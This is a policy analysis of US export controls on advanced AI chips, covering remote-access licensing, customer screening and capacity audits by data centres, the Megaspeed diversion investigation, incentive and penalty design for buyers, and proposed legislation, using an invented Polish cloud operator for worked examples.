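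Officials review licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the Bureau of Industry and Security kept in January 2026 for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm's Kuala Lumpur office would therefore probably not get permission to buy 1,000 H200s, but a local data centre might get permission to rent it the same number. The difference makes some sense because a rental is easier to end than a sale is to reverse, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to find a non-Chinese owner for hardware that only they will use.

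### Amberline's three customers

Amberline, the invented Polish cloud company, now has 5,000 H100s in one data centre. It has three customers:

- A German carmaker rents 2,000 chips.
- A game studio in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, rents 500.
- An online retailer based in Hangzhou rents 600 to recommend products to shoppers.

The carmaker's chips do not count towards the threshold because neither it nor its parent is from Macau or Group D:5. The retailer's chips are exempt because of how it uses them. Only the studio's 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, count, so suppliers can ship Amberline more chips without a licence.

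The table shows what would happen if one customer's circumstances changed and the other two stayed as they were.

| Change | H100s that count | TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| The studio rents 300 more chips | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |
| The retailer trains a language model on 300 of its chips | 800 | 12.6 million | Probably |
| A Shanghai company buys the carmaker | 2,500 | 39.5 million | Yes |

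If the studio wants more chips, Amberline has to get a licence before it provides them, even though the chips are already in the building and paid for. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Poland. The owner or operator of the data centre is responsible, whether or not it took part in the original sale.

The retailer's case is less certain because it depends on whether two customers' computing power is counted together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one passage to computing power supplied to "an entity" from the listed countries, and in another to "companies". A cautious operator would count the two customers together. Amberline also might not notice the change, since the retailer would rent the same number of chips and pay the same bill as before.

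The takeover of the carmaker would immediately raise the count fivefold, even though the work on the chips would not change. Amberline would probably read about the takeover in the news, but it could easily miss the private sale of a smaller customer. Checking ownership only when a customer opens an account is therefore not enough.

Crossing the threshold would also affect Amberline's other business, because the control covers chips destined for the data centre, whichever customer they are for. If the studio had 800 chips, a supplier would need a licence to send Amberline another 1,000 for a French hospital. So Amberline would have a good commercial reason to keep the studio at 700 chips or move it to a separate, unlinked building. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating customers in this way.

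### Services already under way

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to these companies when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", in BIS's words. This threatens their future supply of chips, so it should worry growing operators more than those that already have all the hardware they want.

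Some of these operators have reason to feel that the rules have changed on them. Under the cloud opinions, renting had been outside the regulations. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that chips "for" companies with Chinese parents needed a licence, but it also told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they did not have to stop using the chips they had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the term. In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers, and Morrison Foerster call those claims contestable. One possible dispute is whether a Malaysian company that bought chips mainly to rent them to a Chinese tenant had bought them "for" that tenant.

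The details could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment in particular on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers, which BIS already has legal authority to control. An operator that has had its chips for years could cite the cloud opinions to argue that accepting a new tenant is not a transfer.

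The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would weaken that argument by adding remote access to the activities BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself. When the House passed the bill in January 2026, it still needed the Senate's approval. Even if it became law, BIS would have to write regulations to use the new power, and data centres would still have to find out who their customers were.

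### Screening the customers

The November rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or Group D:5. This is broader than the licence test. A Singapore company with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder has no Chinese parent, but a data centre that rents to it should know about that shareholder and ask what influence the shareholder has.

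Most providers would start with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an inquiry into who a customer is, who owns it and what it does. The provider collects registration documents and traces each shareholder's owners until it reaches individuals or a publicly traded company. It checks the names against government blacklists. It can also find out where the directors work and whose bank account pays the bills.

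Such a check should catch a subsidiary that openly belongs to a Chinese group, and a careless front company whose director also works for a blacklisted one. It is less likely to catch a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. It can also clear a company whose ownership papers are accurate but that rents the chips for somebody else.

Providers earn money from the customers they screen, so an outsider needs to audit the screening. The auditor can repeat the ownership search for a sample of customers and compare the results with the provider's files. The auditor can also read the files on rejected applicants, because a large provider that has never turned anyone away probably isn't screening carefully. A bolder test is to apply for an account through an invented company with a hidden Chinese parent company and see how far the application gets.

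An auditor does not need to sample the biggest customers, because there are few enough to examine them all. In a data centre with 5,000 H100s, at most six customers can each rent 760 or more:

5,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 6.6

A barred company could respond by opening ten accounts with 100 chips each. The auditor would therefore also look for small accounts that share a bank account or contact person, or that regularly move files to the same place. But even a thorough audit mainly tests whether the provider did its job, so a front company that can fool a careful provider may also fool the auditor.

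### Comparing the use with the business

A provider can also ask what the customer wants the chips for and consider whether this fits the rest of its business. The size of the bill is a useful clue. Suppose a furniture importer with annual sales of $5 million rents 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. Over a year it would owe:

2,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $35 million

The importer cannot pay this out of its own sales, so somebody else must be paying. The provider should find out who before it switches on the chips.

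Many honest AI start-ups look much like front companies on paper, with few staff, almost no sales and enormous computing bills that investors pay. A provider that refused all such customers would lose some of its best business, but accepting them all would let in any front company with a plausible website. Asking for the names of the investors and the people who will run the work helps to tell the two apart. These checks are least effective against a real AI company that does its own research on half the chips and lets a barred partner use the rest.

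### Accounting for the capacity

The scheduling software that assigns chips to a cloud provider's customers records who had which chips and when. An auditor can add up these allotments and compare the total with the number of chips in the building.

At Amberline, the three customers account for 3,100 chips. If Amberline's own engineers use another 400, then 1,500 remain. Amberline might say that they are idle, which is expensive but possible. An H100 of the SXM type can draw up to 700 watts, so 1,500 of them working hard would use about a megawatt:

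1,500 × 700 watts = 1,050,000 watts

If the electricity meter shows that the chips are busy, Amberline has an undeclared user. If the reading is consistent with the claim that they are idle, an inspector should check whether the chips are there at all. An audit of use can therefore reveal a diversion that the operator's inventory has concealed.

The operator controls the scheduling records and can falsify them. It is harder to make false records agree with invoices, bank payments and the electricity supplier's figures, so the auditor should see all of these. But even perfect agreement would show only that the listed customers had the chips Amberline assigned to them, not who was behind those customers or what they used the chips for.

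### Why use is harder to check than location

A chip's user can change in seconds, while moving 1,000 chips takes lorries and several days. An inspector who finds a chip in its rack on Tuesday can reasonably expect it to be there on Wednesday. But an inspector who learns that a German carmaker used the chip on Tuesday still knows little about who will use it that night.

Customers also have good reasons for secrecy. A hospital cannot let a cloud company's auditors read patient records, and a carmaker will not want outsiders to see next year's designs. Many customers encrypt their data before it reaches the provider. Some recent chips, including the H100, can keep data hidden from the provider even while processing it. This protects customers from dishonest employees at the data centre, but it also stops the provider's staff from noticing when a customer is misusing the chips.

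Auditors can learn a good deal without reading anyone's data. To bill a customer, a provider already needs to know how many chips the customer used, when, and who paid. An exporting government could require these records from every data centre and examine more closely only those customers whose ownership is unexplained or whose bills are implausible.

Resale weakens these records. Amberline might rent 1,000 chips to a broker in Dubai, which rents them to a software company in Jakarta, which gives a Chinese developer the password. Amberline's records would show only the broker. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, so the chips would still count if the developer was using them, but each extra company in the chain would make it harder to prove that Amberline or its supplier had "knowledge" of that use. Amberline could ban resale in its contracts, or allow it only if the broker names its own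 customers and lets an auditor see their files. The Dubai broker might accept this, but the company in Jakarta has no contract with Amberline and may not know that the condition exists.

Even a provider that knows who its customer is will find it difficult to tell what the customer is doing, because most AI work consists of the same kind of arithmetic. A provider that cannot read the data can still measure electricity use and the traffic between chips. A large training run usually keeps all its chips busy together for days or weeks, while demand for a finished model rises in the daytime and falls at night. These patterns can often distinguish training from running a model, but they don't indicate whether a chemistry model is for medicines or nerve agents.

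The recommender exemption has this problem. Modern recommenders are neural networks too, and large ones need training on many chips. If Amberline's retailer in Hangzhou moved some of its chips to a language model, the meter readings might change slightly, but a seasonal update to its recommender could also explain the change. Amberline could ask the retailer to show it the software, or to run the recommender on machines Amberline had set up to accept only approved programs, but most providers would probably settle for a signed statement.

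### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case of suspected misuse involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia systems. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the timeline. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

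The two departments did not publish what the agents found. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases and did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed maintains that its business is legitimate and lawful.

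Cherney, writing for Reuters, relayed a New York Times report that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to act on that report. He described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and treated the diversion as proven. He relied on the newspaper's investigation, so his letter is not independent evidence.

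Remote service to China, if it happened, would not by itself have broken American export rules as BIS's cloud opinions described them. The legal case depends more on whether Megaspeed moved chips into China without a licence, and whether the company was Chinese in practice despite its registration in Singapore. If it was, its suppliers may have needed a licence to sell to it. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, an aggregator's summary of press reports, identifies these two questions as the focus of the American investigation. An audit of capacity should pick up the gap in the article's title, between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the hardware it appeared to be using. The gap by itself could mean that chips had gone to China, that they were waiting in a warehouse or that the usage data was incomplete.

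According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the company could legally buy its products, had no shareholders in China and showed no signs of diversion. Former American officials told the New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to blacklisted firms should have ruled out the sales anyway. Both could be right on the facts, because a company with no shareholders in China can still take direction from people there. Shareholder records alone could not settle whether Megaspeed did.

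Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since become more guarded. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared his written statements to the two houses of Congress. On 1 December he told House investigators that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was diverting them, and added that Nvidia was looking into recent reports. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that he told the Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Speaking generally, and without admitting that Megaspeed was involved, he also acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

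Members of Congress want to know what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The letters bear on whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense, because if it sold to Megaspeed after a specific government warning, it would find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect anything.

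## Raising and lowering a buyer's access

A buyer will pay for guards, audits and customer screening if doing so gets it more chips or better terms, or protects access it already values. The exporting government therefore needs rewards it can safely give and penalties it can impose.

### What the government can offer

Most buyers want more chips. This is also the riskiest reward for the government to offer, because someone could divert the extra chips and officials would struggle to recover them.

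A faster decision adds no chips to a buyer's limit but can still be worth a lot of money. If a cloud company rents out H100s at $2 an hour each, every day it waits for an order of 5,000 costs it up to $240,000 in revenue:

5,000 × $2 × 24 hours = $240,000

An answer 60 days sooner would bring in up to $14.4 million. To provide it, officials would have to spend more time on the application or make other applicants wait longer.

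Approving several shipments at once saves work. BIS has tried reviewing shipments one at a time under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 rebuilding.tech proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this process cumbersome for BIS and industry. But with a single approval, officials don't check the buyer again before the next delivery. They could keep most of the protection of repeated checks by approving a year's shipments together and releasing each one only if the buyer's latest inventory report is in order.

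An operator with several data centres may also want to move chips between them as demand changes. The government can allow this with little risk if every site has passed the same inspection and the chips respond to location checks. Without those checks, an inspector who finds an empty rack can't easily tell whether the chips were stolen or moved with permission.

Faster decisions and combined approvals are the least risky rewards to offer, since neither raises the number of chips a buyer may hold. But they are valuable only while ordinary approvals are slow. A government that answered every application within a week could offer little extra speed, and deliberately keeping ordinary approvals slow would penalize small, honest buyers that can't afford an audit.

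### A lower limit for ordinary chips

Burga's proposal makes access depend on the chip instead of the buyer. He wrote it for the low-volume exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, while the rule was still on the books. Burga valued a full year's allowance at $42.5 million, or $25,000 per H100. He expected the exception to become the weakest part of the controls, because a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars.

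In countries with a higher risk of diversion, BIS would cut the annual limit from 1,700 H100s to 200. A buyer there could still receive 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. The lower limit would apply to countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States treats as national-security or missile-technology concerns, and to India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

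BIS and other agencies would certify each chip model once, and the certificate would cover every identical chip. To qualify, a model would need at least one of two features. The first would let the exporter and BIS check regularly, perhaps monthly, that a chip had not gone to a barred destination. The second would make the chip much less useful for barred activities, for example by slowing it down when its operating licence lapsed. Either feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it. Sixty days after publishing the rule, BIS would begin accepting applications based on location checks, and after ten months it would also accept those based on slowing the chip. The chipmaker would have to prove that its feature worked, for instance by paying outside testers to attack it, and report any successful tampering. BIS could revoke the certificate.

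The proposal would mainly change the chipmaker's behaviour. Take a Malaysian company that wants 1,000 chips a year. Without a certificate, the chipmaker could sell it only 200 under the exception and would have to seek a licence for the rest:

800 × $25,000 = $20 million

One such customer could justify the work, since Brass and Aarne estimate that developing firmware to add location checks would cost under $1 million. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud providers now sell services that meet the standard. But they already had good encryption to work with, while some of the chip features Burga has in mind still need years of research.

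The proposal would give officials a much better chance of noticing when a buyer breaks its promises, but it would not reward a buyer for better security. The buyer only has to choose the certified model, so a company with excellent guards and one with none would both receive 1,700 chips.

The lower limit would do less to stop smugglers who buy ordinary chips. A smuggler who wanted 1,700 chips would need nine shell companies instead of one. That might cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with $42.5 million for the chips themselves. Nine sets of orders would give sellers more chances to become suspicious, but the added cost would be too small to deter the smuggler.

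Burga argues that his plan carries little risk because it only tightens controls. If smugglers learned to defeat the certified chips' security feature, they could get only the 1,700 chips a year through each company that the exception already allowed. That argument depended on the exception's limit, but the exception appears to have ended with most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS now requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which are on Burga's list. BIS could still exempt certified chips from that requirement, but this would loosen a control. If the security feature then failed, chips would have been exported without a licence review.

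### When diversion does not pay

A buyer that cares only about money will keep its promises if:

chance of detection × value of lost access > gain from diversion

Here is an example with invented figures. A cloud company with 40,000 chips could secretly sell 2,000 of them and make $10,000 on each, for a gain of $20 million. If officials find out, it will lose access to future chips that would have earned it $200 million in profit. Diversion stops paying when the chance of detection is above 10 percent:

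$20 million ÷ $200 million = 10 percent

At 5 percent, the company would expect to lose $10 million and gain $20 million. At 20 percent, it would expect to lose $40 million.

Ten percent sounds easy to reach. An inspector who checks a random sample of 60 chips has about a 95 percent chance of noticing that 5 percent of them are missing, which is the share the company sold. But if officials visit only one site in ten each year, the chance of detection in any year is:

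0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent

The company also has to believe that detection will lead to a penalty. If it thinks officials have a 30 percent chance of catching it and would then cut off its supply only 30 percent of the time, the overall chance of being cut off is 9 percent, and selling the chips is worth the risk.

The value of lost access varies widely between buyers. The table holds the gain constant at $20 million, and all its figures are invented.

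| Buyer | Access it could lose | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with years of orders ahead | $200 million | Above 10% |
| The same company, if another supplier could replace half the value | $100 million | Above 20% |
| Company waiting for the last of five equal shipments | $40 million | Above 50% |
| Front company set up for one purchase | Almost nothing | No chance is high enough |

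Other suppliers weaken the threat of cutting off a buyer's access, because the buyer loses only the difference between American chips and the best alternative. As Chinese chips improve, the United States will need to catch a larger share of diversions to deter the same buyer. Burga warns that broad restrictions also encourage manufacturers to design products without American parts.

A buyer also has less to lose after each delivery. The company in the third row had $200 million at stake before its first shipment. After the fifth, it will have nothing at stake unless it wants newer chips, spare parts or technical support. Releasing chips in instalments therefore works best when the buyer expects to keep growing.

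A barred developer that uses diverted chips for a year keeps the model it trained, even if officials ruin the company that supplied the chips. The developer itself had no lawful access to lose. If a government backs it, it can also offer the intermediary more. If the intermediary's profit per chip rises from $10,000 to $30,000, its total gain is $60 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 30 percent.

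The government has to act against front companies before delivery. It could require a deposit, but with a 25 percent chance of detection the deposit would have to be $80 million, or $40,000 for each of the 2,000 chips. That is more than the chips cost on Burga's figures, and few honest start-ups could pay it. Officials can also check a company's age. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy, describes BIS guidance under which a customer may have to show that it was in business before October 2022. Such a test stops newly registered front companies, but it also excludes new AI firms, and a smuggler can buy an old company that has stopped trading. Threatening the seller with penalties may work better, because a server builder that wants to stay in business has far more to lose than a front company.

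### From an inquiry to a prosecution

If the only penalty is a complete ban, officials will hesitate to use it over a late report, and buyers will learn that late reports go unpunished. A tiered system gives officials a series of smaller steps they are willing to take. The table combines existing American powers with steps that a tiered system would have to add.

| Step | Possible trigger | Effect | Way back |
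|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Inventory and delivery records disagree | The buyer must explain by a deadline; shipments continue | Records or a visit account for the gap |
| Suspension | The buyer misses the deadline or refuses a visit | No new chips | Inspectors get in and find the chips |
| Lower tier | Inspectors confirm careless or repeated breaches | A smaller limit and a licence for every shipment | A year or more of clean checks |
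| Entity List | Officials have evidence that the buyer diverted chips | The buyer needs a licence for the American goods BIS specifies, and will usually not get one | A committee of agencies votes to remove it |
| Prosecution | Evidence of a wilful violation | Fines and prison | Acquittal, or the end of the sentence |

The Entity List is BIS's public list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The agencies can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. BIS can also issue a temporary order that bars a company from American exports during an investigation.

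Prosecution can deter the director of a front company even when losing access would not, because it can punish the director personally. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. But prosecutors need the director to be in the United States or in a country that will extradite them.

Fudan University describes General Prohibition 10, a provision of the export regulations that forbids anyone who knows of a violation involving an item from taking part in further transactions with it. A company that knowingly services diverted servers may therefore also face penalties. That risk makes diverted chips harder to maintain and resell, at least for people who worry about American law.

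Investigations can take years. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed's supply without waiting for charges. Officials have to suspend buyers similarly quickly to prevent further losses, so they will sometimes suspend one that has done nothing wrong.

### When a failed check proves innocent

Most failed checks may turn out to be innocent simply because most buyers are. Imagine 200 buyers, four of which are diverting chips. The checks catch half of the diverters and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest:

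4 × 0.5 = 2 diverters

196 × 0.05 ≈ 10 honest buyers

Of the 12 buyers that fail, ten have done nothing wrong. If failure automatically ended access worth $200 million, an honest buyer would face an expected loss of $10 million per round of checks. Some honest buyers would decide that the larger allocation wasn't worth the risk, and the buyers most confident of deceiving inspectors might be among those that stayed.

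A failed check should therefore start an inquiry with a short deadline. If an assessor at Amberline, the invented Polish cloud company, can't find 12 of its chips, officials could give it three days to explain. Amberline might then show the manufacturer's receipts for 12 chips under repair. Officials would confirm the serial numbers with the manufacturer, record the result and leave Amberline's limit unchanged. They should also ask why its inventory was out of date, since an outdated inventory might hide a future theft.

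If officials held up a shipment during the inquiry and then cleared the buyer, the buyer should get its place in the queue back. It also needs written confirmation that it was cleared, because banks and customers may have heard about the problem. The government could set a deadline so that a suspension ends after, say, 60 days unless officials give reasons for extending it.

Some checks are inconclusive, for example because the host government won't let inspectors in. BIS has an Unverified List for foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. A company on this list can't receive goods under licence exceptions, but BIS can take it off once a check succeeds. This is a sensible penalty for uncertainty because it removes a buyer's privileges without treating the buyer as a smuggler.

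### Chips already delivered

Lowering a buyer's tier affects its future orders but not the chips it already has. If a company with 40,000 H100s falls to a tier with a limit of 1,700, the 38,300 chips above the limit will keep working. BIS can order the company to stop using or moving them, but BIS agents have no police powers abroad. The host government would have to seize the hardware, and it may have no reason to if the company broke American law but not local law. Chips that reach China are very unlikely to be recovered through the courts.

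A company that holds chips can also fight a seizure for the first few years, when the chips are most useful. By the time an order takes effect, the company may be ready to replace them anyway.

Revoking a certificate under Burga's plan would have the same limit. If testers found a way to fake a chip's location after a million chips had been exported, BIS could stop further licence-free sales, but the exported chips would remain in use. An expiring operating licence would be more effective, because officials could refuse to renew it without entering the building.

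Without such a feature, the government has to arrange for the chips' recovery before they ship. It could require the supplier to lease the chips instead of selling them, or make the buyer agree to sell them back at a fixed price after a serious breach. A lease is easier to enforce if the owner is American, since American courts can order the owner to cut off the customer.

### The five-country licence requirement

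In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lowered the access of whole countries. Exporting or reexporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, as does transferring them within any of those countries. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which its rule calls "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence for its choices.

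Suspicion of Singapore and Malaysia was not new. In 2025, Burga had put all of the five countries except Brazil on his list, citing modelling of where smugglers might divert chips.

BIS imposed the requirement under its Export Control Reform Act powers without first asking for comments, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It gave some shipments already on their way a 30-day grace period, according to Morrison Foerster. The affected governments had little time to respond, and Singapore was still studying the details the day after the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

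Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the licence, provided the supplier reports the shipments. A Malaysian company in Johor with round-the-clock guards and a perfect inspection record has to wait for a licence, while an American company next door with worse security does not. The case for the exemption is that American courts can reach an American company's staff and property, and that a large American company has a lot of future access to lose. But American ownership doesn't guarantee good conduct, as prosecutors' allegations against people at the server builder Super Micro suggest. The exemption also gives a Malaysian company no reason to improve its security.

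BIS also threatened governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider several responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for chips
- a worse position in the American system of country groups
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

Import restrictions would put much more pressure on governments, because a government that cares little about data centres may care about its exports of furniture or palm oil. They would also hurt companies that have never bought an AI chip. A government can do things that BIS can't, such as searching a warehouse or arresting a broker, so giving it a reason to act makes some sense. But it needs to know what is expected of it, and BIS's summary of the rule does not define toleration. The summary leaves unclear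 whether a country that investigates every tip but still has smugglers would count as tolerating them.

According to the summary, the Commerce Secretary adds a country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary gives no test for removing a country, such as a fall in diversion or a number of successful inspections, and no date for a review. BIS can always remove a country by amending the rule, and governments can ask it to during the comment period. But a government deciding whether to pay for more customs inspectors would want to know what result would be enough to get it removed.

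Burga's plan included a better basis for changing the list. As more chips reported their locations, BIS would learn which countries were responsible for most diversion and could add or remove countries accordingly. A listed government could cite the same data when it asked for its access back.

### Rewards for American exporters

The American AI Exports Program offers rewards to sellers. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad. On 16 March 2026, the International Trade Administration, which is part of the Commerce Department but separate from BIS, announced a new phase. It invited groups of American companies to propose export packages during a 90-day period starting on 1 April. A package could include chips, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity and applications.

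Fudan University describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium covers everything from hardware to applications and keeps a standard package ready for customers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one project and supplies only what that project needs, so smaller companies can take part. The Commerce Secretary leads the selection, in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Energy and others.

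The Fudan analysis describes this as a shift from controlling every transaction to working through a favoured group of suppliers. That would reduce the number of companies officials have to watch. But the executive order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so joining a consortium doesn't replace a licence. The programme also doesn't set out how a foreign buyer could get more chips by improving its security.

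*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the program to approve deals that the industry would have made anyway. The same objection applies to any reward for security. If a company would have installed alarms anyway, the government gains nothing by giving it a larger allocation for doing so.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would reward American companies more directly, though most of it concerns China. This version, which Republican senator Jim Banks introduced on 30 April, has co-sponsors from both parties. It would require a licence for advanced AI chips going to companies based in or owned from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. BIS would have to send each proposed licence to Congress at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that there were "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer from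 helping its country's military or intelligence services. BIS could not use a general licence to avoid reviewing individual exports.

BIS would have to refuse licences for chips of 21,000 TPP or more, and for chips of 4,800 TPP or more that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. An H100, at about 15,800 TPP, could still qualify for a licence, but a new chip with the same performance could not.

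The April bill would also cancel every existing licence for these buyers, including those of any Chinese company that had kept all its promises. Congress may have good reasons for this, but it would weaken deterrence elsewhere. If a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington will end its access however the buyer behaves, access worth $200 million is worth only $100 million to it. In the earlier example, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would double to 20 percent.

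For other destinations, the April bill would create an exemption for "trusted United States persons". A trusted company would not need the licences that sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the export regulations otherwise require, as long as the chips stayed under its ownership and control and did not go to Macau, Hong Kong or a Group D:5 country. American-owned companies are already exempt from the five-country requirement in section 742.6, so the bill would matter more in the other countries where that section requires a licence. The bill would also stop BIS from withdrawing the new exemption simply by writing a new rule. It does not mention section 744.24, the control on remote access that BIS added seven months later, so a trusted company could still need a licence if it served large Chinese customers.

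The exemption would depend on security as well as nationality. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes strict security, ownership and audit requirements in the House version. Allies would get computing power as a service while American companies kept the hardware, which would also make the chips easier to recover. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for combining congressional oversight with faster exports to trusted allies.

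Banks got the Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It is also in the compromise text that negotiators released on 8 December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Neither report mentions whether the exemption survived the negotiations. Some terms may have changed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes a ban of at least 18 months on the fastest chips, while the April provision barring them specifies no duration.

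A foreign data centre with the same security measures and auditors would not qualify for the exemption as Banks introduced it. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, the Senate bill allows the exemption to be extended later to allied countries. Until that happened, a company in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur with good security could benefit only by renting from an American owner or becoming part of one.

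## Staffing and paying for the checks

A government that lets buyers have more chips if they improve their security takes on a lot of routine work. Officials have to read applications, agree on conditions, compare buyers' reports with suppliers' records, visit data centres and follow up on any inconsistencies. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of this work, as it does for many other goods, including some firearms.

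### From application to follow-up

An exporter applies to BIS's licensing officers, who pass the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without a decision, and interagency committees settle disagreements. Section 750.4 of the export regulations gives BIS nine days to refer an application and the other departments 30 days to respond. The agencies have 90 days to reach a decision or send the case to the president. Some delays, including certain checks on the buyer, don't count towards the 90 days, so a decision can take longer.

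GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes why reviews can take longer than necessary. BIS handles applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments see them in a classified one. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site that few officials outside BIS can open, and Energy Department reviewers did not always know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denial just to start the dispute process, in which BIS has to share more information.

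Reviewers also propose licence conditions. Defense Department officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing this for five, saying the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the transaction. Removing agreed conditions would be a serious problem in a tiered system, because an inspector needs to know exactly which promises bind a buyer.

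After delivery, approved data centres send their reports to BIS, which has to compare them with suppliers' figures. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online platform where AI language models would do much of the document review. Software could find mismatched totals quickly, but an official would still have to contact the buyer and judge its explanation.

BIS calls its inspections "end-use checks". Specialists in the United States choose which shipments to check, and export control officers abroad or visiting agents meet the buyer. In an audit of how BIS enforces its controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that specialists had no consistent way of choosing shipments. One searched the past 12 months of transactions and another went back five years. The specialists relied heavily on spreadsheets and manual searches to sift millions of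 shipping records, and recorded the results in an old case system that BIS had designed to track investigations.

If an officer finds a violation, a specialist is supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead, but this doesn't always happen. In a second audit, published in June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong over five years. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to review the records one by one. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and plans to replace its data systems.

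### BIS's staff and budget

BIS had 585 funded posts in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, and 52 of them were vacant. The unit that handles licences had 218 posts, one more than in 2013, while its workload had grown by half. Using the 2024 number of posts for 2023, the comparison is:

2013: 24,782 applications ÷ 217 posts ≈ 114 per post

2023: 37,943 applications ÷ 218 posts ≈ 174 per post

BIS's workload figures include the number of applications but not the staff time each one takes, so we can't tell from them how many more officers a new licence requirement would need.

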